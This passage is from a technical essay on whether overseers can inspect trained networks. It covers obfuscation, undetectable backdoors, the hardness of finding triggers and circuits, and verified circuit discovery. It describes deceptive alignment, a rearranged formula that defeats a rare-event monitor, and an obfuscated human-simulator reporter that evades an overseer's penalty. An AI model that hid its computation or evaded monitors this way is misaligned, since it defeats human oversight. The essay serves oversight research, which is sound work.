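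- **Learning with errors.** Linear equations modulo a prime look random once a small error has been added to each.
- **Learning parity with noise, over large fields.** The same holds if the errors are large but affect only a few of the equations.
- **Local pseudorandom generators.** Some function stretches n random bits into n^(1+τ) bits that look random, for a constant τ > 0, although each output bit depends on only a constant number of input bits.

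The construction needs all four assumptions to hold even against attackers with subexponential running time, who may take 2^(λᶜ) steps, where λ is a security parameter that sets the size of the problem and c is some positive constant. Nobody has proved any of the four, and all would be false if P = NP. According to *Separating Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (2026), an attacker with a large quantum computer could break the first, the bilinear-map assumption, and no construction from well-founded assumptions yet resists quantum attacks.

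People often describe the guarantee of indistinguishability obfuscation as stronger than it is. For example, an overview of ARC's research says that a polynomial-time observer of the obfuscated code can learn nothing about the original algorithm "beyond its input-output behavior". That is the guarantee of virtual black-box obfuscation, which is impossible in general. Indistinguishability obfuscation may reveal much more. Barak and colleagues illustrate this with an obfuscator that is far too slow to use. It goes through all circuits of the given size in alphabetical order and outputs the first one that computes the same function as the original. It gives the same output for any two equivalent circuits of equal size, so it meets the definition perfectly. But Goldwasser and Rothblum point out that it may reveal a small circuit equivalent to the original, which for some functions reveals a lot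 of information.

If P equaled NP, this obfuscator would run in polynomial time, so indistinguishability obfuscation would exist even though there would be no one-way functions and no cryptography based on them. Proofs that use indistinguishability obfuscation to hide a secret therefore usually assume one-way functions as well.

Goldwasser and Rothblum describe more accurately what stays hidden. They define a best-possible obfuscator as one whose output leaks no more than any other program of similar size that computes the same function, and they prove that for efficient obfuscators this is equivalent to indistinguishability obfuscation. An example from Barak and colleagues shows the difference. Alice discovers a fast way to factor integers and wants to sell Bob a program that uses it to break the RSA cryptosystem, without giving him the factoring method. With a virtual black box, Bob would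 learn only what he could learn by running the program. A best-possible obfuscator hides Alice's method if some equivalent program of similar size hides it, but otherwise may reveal it.

Another limit, more important for oversight, is that the guarantee covers only programs that give the same output for every input. Telling such programs apart matters only to an overseer who wants to know what the model has computed along the way, not just what it outputs. For instance, two networks might predict the same camera picture for every plan, although only one represents whether a person is standing in front of the camera. But if one program behaves well and the other occasionally doesn't, they compute different functions, and the definition alone doesn't guarantee that an overseer can tell them apart.

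### One changed answer

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, extend the argument to programs that behave differently. They study backdoors, which are changes that make a model misbehave on inputs containing a secret trigger. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir had already shown that, under cryptographic assumptions, a model's supplier can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection of the model will detect. Christiano and colleagues therefore define a game in which the defender has an easier task, judging whether one particular input sets off a backdoor.

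1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f from some class of functions.
2. Chance picks the trigger x\* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses another function f\* from the class, which must give a different answer from f on x\* but may disagree with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. With equal probability, the defender gets either f and a fresh random input, or f\* and x\*. The defender sees the function's full description and has to say which pair it is.

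The trigger x\* must be random because an attacker who knew it before choosing f could start with a function that already had an oddity at x\* and remove it. The defender would then be unable to tell which of the two functions was the original.

With unlimited computation, the defender's chances depend on the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs, d, that functions in the class can label with 0s and 1s in every possible combination. The best achievable confidence is 1 − Θ(dε) or one half, whichever is larger, where Θ means "up to a constant factor". To achieve it, the defender draws a random sample of other inputs, labels them with the function they were given, and uses a learning algorithm to predict the label of the suspicious input. They repeat this with many samples and reject the input if most of the predictions disagree with the function's answer.

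Suppose d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. The proof then uses samples of about 200,000 inputs. A sample of this size has at most about a one-in-five chance of including any input on which f and f\* disagree, and it is large enough for the learning algorithm to be wrong at most 0.5% of the time. The defender then fails at most about 1.5% of the time, plus an amount that shrinks towards zero as they take more votes.

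The learning algorithm in this proof takes exponential time. If the class has a polynomial-time learning algorithm, the defender can use that instead, so every class that is efficient to learn is also efficient to defend. But Christiano and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no polynomial-time defender can protect the class of all polynomial-size circuits. This holds even if f and f\* disagree on only one of the 2ⁿ possible inputs. One-way functions make the correct answer at that input look random to anyone without the secret key, so a wrong answer looks no different. Obfuscation hides that the program treats the input specially. The defender therefore does at most negligibly better than random guessing.

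A defender with unlimited time would almost certainly win the same game. If each circuit can be described in a million bits, there are at most 2^1,000,000 circuits, so d is at most a million. For n = 100, dε is then below 10⁻²⁴. A defender with limited time has the same information, so it fails to recognise the trigger only because it lacks the time to use that information.

Other classes, such as decision trees, are very easy to defend. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If inputs are uniformly random, the defender only has to check the leaf's depth. Say the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and ε is 2⁻⁶⁰. Suppose x\* reaches a leaf at depth a in f and at depth b in f\*. The two trees disagree on every input that reaches both of those leaves, which is at least 2^−(a+b) of all inputs. So a + b is at least 60, and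 one of the two leaves must be at depth 30 or more. A random input has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a leaf that deep in f, so the deep leaf is almost certainly in f\*. The defender rejects any input that reaches such a leaf. This takes about as long as running the tree once, so the overhead doesn't grow with the model.

The method works because a decision tree's structure is visible. Christiano and colleagues also give an example, found by Thomas Read, of a formula whose structure is hidden. With twenty inputs, let f output 1 when the last two inputs are both 1. Let f\* do the same, but also output 1 when the first nineteen inputs are all 1. The two disagree on only one of the 1,048,576 inputs, which is nineteen 1s followed by a 0. In the natural way of writing f\*, one part of the formula checks for nineteen 1s and switches on for only two in a million random inputs,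 so a monitor that flags rare events would detect it. Read rewrote the formula so that this check is spread over all the gates. Every gate then receives every pattern of inputs at least an eighth of the time, so the monitor detects nothing unusual.

Read's formula contains no cryptography, and simplifying it with ordinary algebra would reveal the hidden check. Still, it shows that a little rearrangement can defeat a reasonable monitor. The paper leaves it as an open question whether a better monitor could efficiently defend all formulas of this kind.

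### Triggers and proofs of absence

The defender in this game already has a suspicious input, but an overseer who has to approve a model before its release doesn't, and must ask whether any input would trigger a given output. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) studies this question for ReLU networks, using linear constraints, such as "this input is between 0 and 1", to specify the permitted inputs and the outputs to look for. The paper proves that deciding whether any permitted input leads to one of those outputs is NP-complete, and that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

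The obvious certificate for a "yes" is the input itself, but an input made of real numbers might take too many digits to write down, which left a gap in earlier proofs. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of the active ReLU units. Once this list is fixed, the remaining constraints are linear, and a computer can solve them in polynomial time. The problem can therefore be solved by trying every combination of active and inactive units, which means about a billion linear problems for 30 units and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300. This search takes polynomial time if the number of ReLU units is bounded, but it is of little help with a large network.

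To prove hardness, they translate a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the question is whether any assignment of true and false satisfies all of them. Small groups of units carry out NOT and OR, and another unit counts the satisfied conditions. The inputs have to stand for true and false, but a network also accepts values in between. Sälzer and Lange therefore attach a check to each input x, which computes

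z = ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½.

This is zero only if x is 0 or 1. If the output constraints require every z to be zero and the count to equal the number of conditions, a suitable input exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

These networks are straightforward. An engineer could label every unit with its purpose and have a complete, readable account of the algorithm, but finding out whether any input produces the forbidden output would be just as hard. The difficulty therefore doesn't come from obfuscation, and reverse-engineering the network doesn't remove it.

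The overseer's problem is harder because they hope to confirm that a network has no trigger. If every trigger-free network had a short proof of this that could be checked in polynomial time, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false. If they are right, some trigger-free networks have no such proof, so neither the developer nor an AI assistant could supply one. Obfuscated programs are easier in this respect, because whoever obfuscated a program can give the overseer the original and the random bits they used. The overseer can then rerun the obfuscator and compare the results.

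Sälzer and Lange note that practical networks easily meet the structural requirements for hardness. But the hardness result is worst-case, so a typical trained network may be easier to check than one built from a difficult logic puzzle.

### From possible programs to trained ones

In these proofs, someone makes each obfuscated program by starting with a readable program, choosing a secret at random and running an obfuscator. Nobody involved in training a system knows such a secret, and there may never have been a readable version of the system to hide.

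An overseer with about as much compute as the training run used may still be unable to understand the result. A training run of T operations can't have solved a problem that takes far more than T operations, which limits what the weights can contain. But a short computation with a one-way function can produce something that would take far more than T operations to untangle.

A better argument is that training optimizes for accurate predictions, and obfuscating a program doesn't make its predictions more accurate. An obfuscated program may also be larger and slower than the original, so obfuscation would waste capacity in a network of fixed size. This is a good reason to doubt that training builds cryptographic obfuscation by accident, but it isn't a proof.

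Christiano and colleagues similarly consider it unlikely that ordinary training would produce their construction, but they find it much more plausible that a trained model would be obfuscated in an informal sense. Barak and colleagues joke that "total unintelligibility is the natural state of computer programs" and that programmers must work to keep their code from becoming unintelligible. Training has no step that does this work. However, the hardness theorems don't apply to this informal obfuscation, so an overseer can't use them to determine how much computation it would take to undo.

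Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well when it detects signs of training and badly when they are absent. The analogy is imperfect, and the differences could make deception either easier or harder to detect than a backdoor. An overseer may have the training data and a record of the whole run, which could reveal what is hidden in the finished weights. In the paper's own construction, for example, a defender with the original secret key could easily recognise the trigger. But a deceptive model doesn't have to cope with a randomly chosen trigger, as the attacker in the game does. A defence that trains fresh models and takes a vote might therefore fail against deception, because the same kind of training produced it. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about methods like the leaf-depth check, which examine how a model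 arrived at a particular answer, but they have few examples of them.

Training could favour obfuscation in one situation, when the overseer penalises whatever they can detect. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022) describes an example from a contest on eliciting latent knowledge, which drew 197 proposals. The contest concerned a reporter, a model trained to answer questions about what a predictor knows. The reporter is meant to become a direct translator, which answers with what the predictor believes is happening. It might instead become a human simulator, which answers with what a person watching the camera would believe. Both would score well if people wrote the training answers from what they could see.

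The human simulator has to include some model of a person to predict that person's beliefs, so some entrants proposed detecting it by looking for that model. The overseer could penalise any reporter whose internal activations help another AI predict human behaviour, or that needs only small changes to become a good predictor of humans itself.

The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a deliberately obfuscated human simulator. It gives the same answers as the plain one, but its model of the person is too scrambled to reuse easily. Extracting that model could be much harder than training a new one from scratch, so the overseer's test would not flag the reporter. The counterexample depends on human simulation being much simpler and faster than direct translation. Suppose the plain simulator needs 1 unit of computation, the obfuscated one 10 and the direct translator 100, and that training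 selects whichever needs the least. Training then selects the plain simulator if there is no penalty, and the obfuscated one if the penalty is large enough. If the direct translator needed only 5 units, a large enough penalty would lead training to select it, as intended.

The Alignment Research Center gives indistinguishability obfuscation as an extreme example, saying it would make the reporter useless for almost anything except as a black box. This claim again goes further than the definition. But the counterexample only requires a reporter that is hard to adapt. By Goldwasser and Rothblum's result, a properly obfuscated reporter will be hard to adapt if any equivalent program of similar size is. Simpler kinds of scrambling would also have been enough to defeat the proposals the contest received.

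This counterexample is hypothetical, and nobody has observed it in a trained model. An obfuscated simulator might use little enough computation to score best, yet a training method that moves by small steps might not reach it, because each step has to improve the score. A half-scrambled model of a person, for example, might answer questions badly and still fail the overseer's test. But the counterexample weakens the argument that nothing in training favors obfuscation, because the overseer's penalty does. An overseer who inspects the network without training against the findings doesn't create that incentive.

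## Finding the part of a network that produces a behaviour

If a small group of neurons produces the behaviour an overseer cares about, the overseer may only need to find and understand that group, rather than the whole network. Interpretability researchers call such a group a circuit. In the camera example, the overseer might hope that a few hundred neurons out of millions account for the predicted smiling face.

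"Account for" can mean several things, and some take far more computation to establish than others. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) expresses the main meanings as exact questions, called circuit queries, and works out how hard each is to answer. It studies multilayer perceptrons, in which every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next. Large language models contain blocks of this kind, so the results also bear on searches for individual neurons inside them.

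### What counts as a circuit

Let M(x) be the network's output on an input x, and let C be a set of its neurons.

- C is a sufficient circuit if it gives the same output on its own, with every other neuron removed, so that C(x) = M(x).
- C is an ablation circuit if removing it from the network changes the output.
- C is a patched circuit if it can carry the answer for one input over to another. A researcher runs the network on an input y and records the activations, then runs it on x while overwriting the neurons in C with the recorded values. The output has to become M(y).
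- C is a necessary circuit if it shares at least one neuron with every sufficient circuit.

A sufficient circuit may not be a necessary one when a network has a backup. If two separate groups of neurons can each produce the smiling face, each group is a sufficient circuit, but removing one may change nothing because the other can still produce the face. A necessary circuit has to include at least one neuron from each group.

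Each query has a local and a global version. A local circuit has to behave as required on a given input or list of inputs, and a global circuit has to do so on every possible input. The overseer also sets a limit, u, on the circuit's size. Without a limit, finding a sufficient circuit would be trivial, since the whole network is one.

| Query | Local version | Global version |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit of at most u neurons | NP-complete | Complete for the second level of the hierarchy |
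| Ablation circuit of at most u neurons | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Patched circuit of at most u neurons | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Necessary circuit of at most u neurons | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Whether the output survives the removal of any k neurons from a given set | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Number of sufficient circuits | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Neurons active on every input in one list and on none in another | Polynomial | Open |
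| Sufficient circuit with one known breaking point | Polynomial | Open |

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. The class #P contains the problems of counting the certificates for an NP question, which can be much harder than finding one. An overseer might want such a count to judge whether a rough search is likely to find a circuit.

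The global version of the sufficient-circuit query is harder because the circuit must match the network on every possible input, as in the search for an equivalent fifty-gate circuit. Checking a local candidate takes one run per listed input. If each input consists of 40 yes-or-no values, checking a global candidate by trying every possible input takes about 1.1 trillion runs.

Looking for neurons that respond to a concept takes little computation. The overseer runs the network on two lists of inputs, such as plans that put a person in front of the camera and plans that don't, and notes which neurons are active on all of the first list and none of the second. The search still takes little computation if the overseer also requires that silencing the neurons changes the output. But the overseer has to know which list each input belongs in, and there may be no neuron that separates the lists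 cleanly.

The survival query is also manageable if the overseer suspects only a few neurons. With 20 suspected neurons and one input, the overseer can try every combination in about a million runs. Each additional neuron doubles the number of runs.

In 2020 Barceló and others analysed how hard it is to explain a multilayer perceptron's decision in terms of its inputs, for example by finding a few input values that fix the output whatever the other values are. Adolfi and colleagues strengthened the known hardness results for that problem by proving that it stays hard with only one hidden layer. Ramaswamy considered circuits in 2019, but in abstract models of biological networks, and Adolfi and colleagues say that such results can't inform circuit discovery in artificial networks.

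### Why small circuits are hard to find

Suppose someone wants to know whether a group of 100 people includes ten who all know one another. This is an example of the clique problem, which is NP-hard. Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a small sufficient circuit is hard by translating the clique problem into a network with four layers:

1. The first layer is a single input neuron, which is on.
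2. The second layer has one neuron for each person. The input neuron switches them all on.
3. The third layer has one neuron for each pair of people who know each other. It switches on only if both people's neurons are on.
4. The output neuron gives 1 only if at least 45 of the pair neurons are on, because ten people make 45 pairs.

Suppose the group contains at least 45 pairs who know each other, so that the full network outputs 1. The overseer asks for a sufficient circuit of at most 57 neurons. Any such circuit needs the input neuron, the output neuron and 45 pair neurons, which leaves ten neurons for people. Ten people can supply 45 pairs only if they all know one another, so the circuit exists exactly when the group contains ten mutual acquaintances. There are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose ten people from 100, and no known method avoids this kind of combinatorial growth in every case.

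An engineer could label every neuron in this network, as with the networks that Sälzer and Lange built from logic puzzles. The difficulty comes entirely from choosing a small set of neurons from exponentially many possible sets. The theorem therefore applies to the computation needed to find a *short* account of a behaviour, and an overseer who can use a longer one, perhaps because a computer will read it, may not need that much computation.

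The network in the proof has only four layers, one input and one output, so the problem is hard even for shallow networks. Adolfi and colleagues make this precise using parameterized complexity. In this framework, a problem is manageable when some feature of it, k, is small if a method can solve it in f(k) × nᶜ steps, where n is the size of the problem, c is a constant and f can be any function, however fast it grows. Suppose k is the number of neurons in the circuit. Trying every set of five neurons in a network of a million takes about 8 × 10²⁷ attempts, and adding a sixth neuron multiplies that number by more than 100,000. Under a standard but unproved assumption, no method can solve the problem within f(k) × nᶜ steps. The same holds if k is the network's depth, its number of inputs or outputs, or its largest weight. Limiting depth and width together does help, but only because it limits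 the size of the whole network.

Finding an approximate answer is also hard. Under similar assumptions, no polynomial-time method can always find a sufficient circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or get as close to the smallest as the overseer likes in exchange for more time. The problem remains hard for methods that may occasionally fail. These results alone don't rule out a method that always finds a sufficient circuit within, say, a factor of two of the smallest, but for necessary circuits the proof rules out any constant factor.

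### A circuit with one known breaking point

Since small circuits are hard to find, Adolfi and colleagues propose looking for quasi-minimal circuits instead. A quasi-minimal circuit is a sufficient circuit with at least one known breaking point, which is a neuron whose removal changes the circuit's output. It may also contain any number of neurons that do nothing useful. Ramaswamy had used a similar idea.

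Take a network with eight hidden neurons between its input and its output. On the input the overseer wants to explain, they contribute these amounts to the output neuron:

| Neuron | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The output is 1 if the total is at least 4, and 0 otherwise. The full network reaches 13, so it outputs 1. With all eight neurons removed, the total is 0 and so is the output. If the overseer removes neurons in numerical order, the output must change somewhere along the way, and they can find such a place by repeatedly halving the range:

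1. Remove neurons 1 to 4. The others contribute 6, so the output is still 1.
2. Remove neurons 1 to 6. The others contribute 2, so the output is 0. The change lies between four removals and six.
3. Remove neurons 1 to 5. The others contribute 3, so the output is 0.

Removing four neurons preserves the output and removing a fifth changes it, so the quasi-minimal circuit is {5, 6, 7, 8} and neuron 5 is its breaking point. The search took three runs, whereas trying every subset would have taken 256. The same search over a trillion neurons would take about 40 runs. It works even if the output switches back and forth as neurons are removed, because the overseer always keeps one point where the circuit works and a later point where it doesn't.

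The result has three shortcomings. Any two of neurons 6, 7 and 8 are unnecessary, because neuron 5 reaches 4 with any one of them. The search also missed neuron 3, which is a sufficient circuit by itself. Finally, the result holds only for this input. If neuron 5 is inactive on another input while the rest stay active, the full network reaches 10 and outputs 1, but the circuit reaches only 3 and outputs 0.

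Adolfi and colleagues use quasi-minimality to explain the mixed record of popular pruning methods. One such method, which Conmy and others published in 2023, goes through a network's components one at a time and removes each one if doing so has little effect on the behaviour. In the eight-neuron network, testing the neurons in order from 1 to 8 leaves the circuit {5, 8}, and testing them from 8 to 1 leaves {3}. Both circuits pass the test on the chosen input, but they share no neurons.

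The method runs in polynomial time, so it can't reliably solve the NP-hard queries unless P equals NP. Adolfi and colleagues argue that it is good at finding quasi-minimal circuits, which have some of the useful properties of minimal ones. This would explain why researchers often find interesting circuits that contain superfluous parts, vary with the settings and disagree with the full network on new inputs. The last problem also has a simpler explanation, since a method that tests only the given inputs doesn't select for circuits that work on others. According to the theory, testing for agreement on all inputs is a much harder problem, so researchers can't expect a small improvement to fix the method.

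### Circuits that come with a proof

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) covers a case between local and global circuits. It proves that a circuit agrees with the full network on every input in a continuous region, such as all images within a small distance of three given ones.

Hadad and colleagues place a copy of the circuit beside the full network and feed both the same input. They then use a verifier, a program that tries to prove limits on what a network can output, to show that the two outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance anywhere in the chosen region of inputs. In effect, the verifier searches for a trigger, here an input on which the circuit and the network disagree, and must prove that none exists. Components are removed one at a time, as in ordinary pruning, but only if the verifier can prove that the smaller circuit still agrees with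 the network.

They compared this with pruning that tests only sampled inputs, on four small image networks. In three of the networks, the components were filters, which are groups of neurons that detect the same pattern in different parts of an image.

| Network | Components | Time, sampled | Time, proved | Circuit size, sampled | Circuit size, proved | Sampled circuits that held throughout the region |
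|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 0.23 s | 2,971 s | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 0.11 s | 991 s | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% |
| MNIST | 31 neurons | 0.31 s | 612 s | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 0.01 s | 180 s | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% |

More than half of the sampled circuits failed somewhere in the region, even though every point in it was close to an image on which they had worked. The proved circuits worked throughout the region and were only slightly larger. But the proofs took roughly 2,000 to 18,000 times as long, with a network of 72 components needing about 50 minutes. The proofs also cover only that region, so they wouldn't apply to the unfamiliar inputs that worry an overseer most.

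Hadad and colleagues also ran a version that addresses a common criticism of ablation. Setting a removed neuron to zero may give it a value it never has in normal use, which can make the result misleading. Their version instead lets the removed components take any values they could take together on some input in a region, and requires proof that the circuit still agrees with the network. Circuits found by setting the other components to zero or to their average values met this standard between 33% and 63% of the time.

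#### How small is small enough

A circuit can pass a fairly strict test of minimality and still contain unnecessary parts. Suppose three neurons a, b and c each output x, for x between 0 and 1, and the network computes a − b + c, which equals x. Removing any one neuron changes the result to 0 or 2x, so all three look essential, but removing both a and b leaves c, which still gives x. Hadad and colleagues call the three-neuron circuit locally minimal because no single neuron can be removed. A circuit is subset-minimal if no group of components can be removed, and cardinally minimal if it has the fewest components possible. A subset-minimal circuit may not be the smallest. In the eight-neuron network, {5, 8} is subset-minimal although {3} is cardinally minimal.

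One-at-a-time removal can get stuck at a circuit like {a, b, c}. Hadad and colleagues prove that if adding components to a working circuit never stops it working, a property they call monotonicity, this procedure always reaches a subset-minimal circuit. The procedure then needs only one check per component. This partly answers the question Adolfi and colleagues had left open of how hard it is to find a circuit of any size with no superfluous parts.

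The proof that their own standard is monotonic relies on a strong condition. Roughly, if one input in the region produces certain activations in one group of neurons, and another input produces certain activations in a second group, then a single input must be able to produce both. Two neurons that always have the same activation violate this condition, because no input can switch one on and the other off. Trained networks are likely to contain many neurons with correlated activations, so the proof may often not apply to them.

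Hadad and colleagues search for the smallest circuit using blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal always ruins the behaviour. If the standard is monotonic, the smallest set that overlaps every blocking set is also the smallest working circuit. In the eight-neuron network, neuron 3 is enough by itself, so every blocking set includes it and the set {3} overlaps them all. Finding the smallest such set is NP-hard in general, but modern solvers often handle it well.

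The experiments searched only for blocking sets of up to three components, which gives a lower limit on the size of any working circuit. On the 31-neuron network, some circuits found by one-at-a-time removal matched this limit, so no smaller circuit would work. A network of that size has 4,991 sets of one to three neurons, compared with 2.1 billion subsets in all. But the number of sets to check grows with the cube of the network's size, so a million neurons would give about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ sets, each of which might need its own proof. Limiting the search to small sets can also make it useless, as in the eight-neuron network, where the smallest blocking set has five members.

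Verifiers can now handle some networks with millions of parameters, but Hadad and colleagues say that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, remain a major challenge. Their method depends on these verifiers, so it can scale to larger networks only as verification improves.

### Faster searches without a guarantee

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitLasso, a method that aims to find circuits in language models with as little computation as possible. Most existing methods either intervene on a component and measure the effect on the output, or estimate that effect from gradients. Both require extra passes through the model. CircuitLasso needs only the activations recorded while the model runs normally. It uses linear regression to predict each component's activation from those of earlier components,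 with a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero. The remaining nonzero coefficients identify the connections in the circuit.

CircuitLasso took an average of 16.3 seconds per task on 17 tasks from a benchmark of transformers whose circuits are known in advance, while the strongest gradient-based method in the comparison took 49.1 seconds. Their accuracy was similar, with CircuitLasso averaging 3.16 wrong or missing connections and the gradient-based method 2.98.

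The savings were larger when Yin and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to re-express a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. People often find these features easier to interpret than neurons. The team looked for features that encoded gender in models that predicted people's professions from short biographies. On models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters, CircuitLasso was about 7 to 8.5 times as fast as an existing method based on interventions. These times exclude the hours people spend interpreting the features, and the search covered only one layer.

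A threefold or even eightfold speed-up is consistent with the hardness results, because CircuitLasso solves a much easier problem. It searches for a sparse set of linear relationships between activations, which isn't guaranteed to be a sufficient circuit, let alone the smallest one. Even so, the number of possible connections between two layers grows with the square of the number of features per layer, reaching 900 million when each layer has 30,000 features.

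The method's speed also makes it less reliable. In GPT-2 small, an early language model, it linked a feature for words such as "himself" to one for hunger and thirst. Yin and colleagues call this link spurious and suspect that the two kinds of word often appear together in the data. An overseer who wants to know what caused an output would have to test such links by intervening. They would also have to account for connections the method missed, which made up 81% of its errors on the benchmark.

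### More than one right answer

Even an overseer with unlimited computation may not find *the* circuit behind a behaviour, because there may be many. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied this in networks small enough to search completely. Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They checked every possible circuit and found 85 that computed the function perfectly.

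They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. XOR can be computed in at least two ways:

- Check that at least one input is 1, check that they aren't both 1, and require both conditions.
- Check for "B but not A", check for "A but not B", and accept either.

To test whether a network uses a particular algorithm, a researcher matches each intermediate step of the algorithm to a group of neurons. They then change the value of a step, make the corresponding change to the neurons, and check whether the algorithm and the network still give the same output. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms this way. Both passed perfectly, with 159 perfect matches between the two algorithms and different parts of the network.

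An overseer who only wants to predict or control the output could use any of these explanations, provided it kept working on the inputs that matter. The result is more troubling for an overseer who wants to know which of two mechanisms produced an output. If the smiling face could come from a real person or a taped photograph, the overseer can't tell which from an explanation that passes every test when a conflicting explanation also passes. Larger networks may give researchers more behaviour to test explanations against, which could rule some out. But they also contain far more circuits, and the XOR experiment can't show which effect is stronger.

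### Whether trained networks are easier

The hardness results concern the worst case, and the network of acquaintances does not resemble any network that people would train. Many NP-hard problems are manageable in practice. For example, SAT solvers, which are programs for logic puzzles like 3SAT, often solve large instances from real engineering work.

Adolfi and colleagues accept part of this objection. The local sufficient, ablation and patched circuit queries are NP-complete, so a computer can quickly translate any of them into a SAT problem and give it to a solver. They propose this approach but don't test it on trained networks. The global sufficient-circuit query has no such quick translation if, as most complexity theorists think, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy doesn't collapse into NP.

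Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have some internal structure that makes circuits easier to find, but say that the evidence so far is against it. That evidence consists mostly of experiments in which existing methods found circuits that were unfaithful, too large or inconsistent with one another. One would expect such failures if the queries were hard on trained networks, but also if the methods were poor or researchers had tested them on too few inputs. Adolfi and colleagues also suggest that worst-case analysis gives a lower bound on the difficulty of real cases. The theorems don't imply this, since a problem can be hard on some networks and easy on all the ones that training produces.

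Hadad and colleagues provide a small piece of evidence on the other side. In a trained network with 31 neurons, they sometimes proved that a circuit was the smallest possible, which is one of the hard queries. Checking all 2.1 billion subsets would have taken more than a thousand years at about 20 seconds each, the average time per check in their first experiment on that network. So the network had structure that a good method could exploit, but one tiny network can't show how the difficulty grows with size.

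Adolfi and colleagues discuss redundancy more concretely than any other kind of structure. If a network produces the same behaviour in many ways, it contains many sufficient circuits, and a rough search is more likely to find one. But each circuit may support a different explanation, as with the 85 circuits in the XOR network. The overseer would then need less computation to find a circuit and more to work out which explanation to believe.

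## Acquiring the theory that explains why a procedure works

An overseer may untangle a procedure, find the circuit that carries it out and read every step, but they still need a theory to know why the steps give good answers.

Christiano's log-determinant procedure, for example, fills in a table of numbers with the values that give the largest log-determinant under certain constraints, then outputs one entry as its forecast. A very small table is enough to show what a theory would add.

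### What the rows mean

Suppose the table has a row for each of three propositions: the stock market is open today, the market will rise, and the central bank will cut interest rates. Everyone knows that the market is open. The only other known fact is that a cut guarantees a rise. If p is the entry for a rise and q the entry for a cut, the constraints settle the rest of the table:

| | Open | Rise | Cut |
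|---|---|---|---|
| **Open** | 1 | p | q |
| **Rise** | p | p | q |
| **Cut** | q | q | q |

The determinant of this table is q(1 − p)(p − q). It is largest when p = 2/3 and q = 1/3, so the procedure forecasts a two-thirds chance of a rise.

An engineer could repeat this calculation without knowing that the rows stood for anything. Someone who knows what they stand for can see three possible cases: a cut with a rise, a rise without a cut, and neither. Their probabilities are q, p − q and 1 − p, which are the three factors of the determinant. The product of three probabilities that add up to 1 is largest when they are equal, so the procedure assigns the three cases equal probability, which is sensible if nothing else is known about them.

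The same interpretation makes the procedure look worse on a slightly different problem. This problem adds the proposition that companies will report strong earnings, and a cut and strong earnings together guarantee a rise, though neither does alone. Christiano's constraint is that the entry for "cut and earnings" can't exceed the entry for "cut and rise" or "earnings and rise". The procedure then gives each of the three uncertain propositions a probability of 1/2 and each pair 1/4, just as it would without that guarantee.

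The probabilities in the table imply that at least one of the three events must happen, which nothing in the known facts supports. A cut and strong earnings occur together with probability 1/4 and always bring a rise, so all three events occur together with probability 1/4. No two of them occur without the third. Each event has a total probability of 1/2, so each must also occur alone with probability 1/4. These four probabilities add up to 1, which leaves nothing for the case where none of the events happens.

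The argument for the procedure is therefore only partly good. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano similarly expects that if the procedure worked well, this would be "largely an empirical fact" that simple theorems could not establish.

Christiano warns that a good argument for why a procedure works could be much longer than the procedure and much harder to find, so the overseer may be unable to obtain it. Training scores each forecast, which helps the search for a good procedure, but there may be no comparable score for a half-finished theory. If the procedure fills one page and the argument a thousand, just reading the argument takes a lot of work, and even a debate between perfect debaters might have to run longer to cover it.

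Christiano suggests that the overseer could instead work backwards from the procedure's success. The overseer can fairly easily learn that the forecasts are good, but that claim has to include a description of the whole procedure, so a Bayesian would give it a low prior probability and look for a simpler explanation. One candidate is that these constraints, followed by this maximisation, happen to produce tables that predict well. Another is that tables with larger log-determinants describe the world better, once each row is matched to the right proposition. The second would explain both why the constraints agree with known facts and why the forecasts succeed. If it is simpler than two separate explanations, the Bayesian will come to favour it and, in doing so, learn what the rows mean.

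Christiano calls this discussion "pretty speculative" and has no formal account of Bayesian reasoning that covers it. The overseer would still have to search for the right meanings. There are about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ ways to match 100 rows with 100 propositions, so the search is feasible only if the constraints let the overseer work out the meanings of a few rows at a time.

### The simplex method

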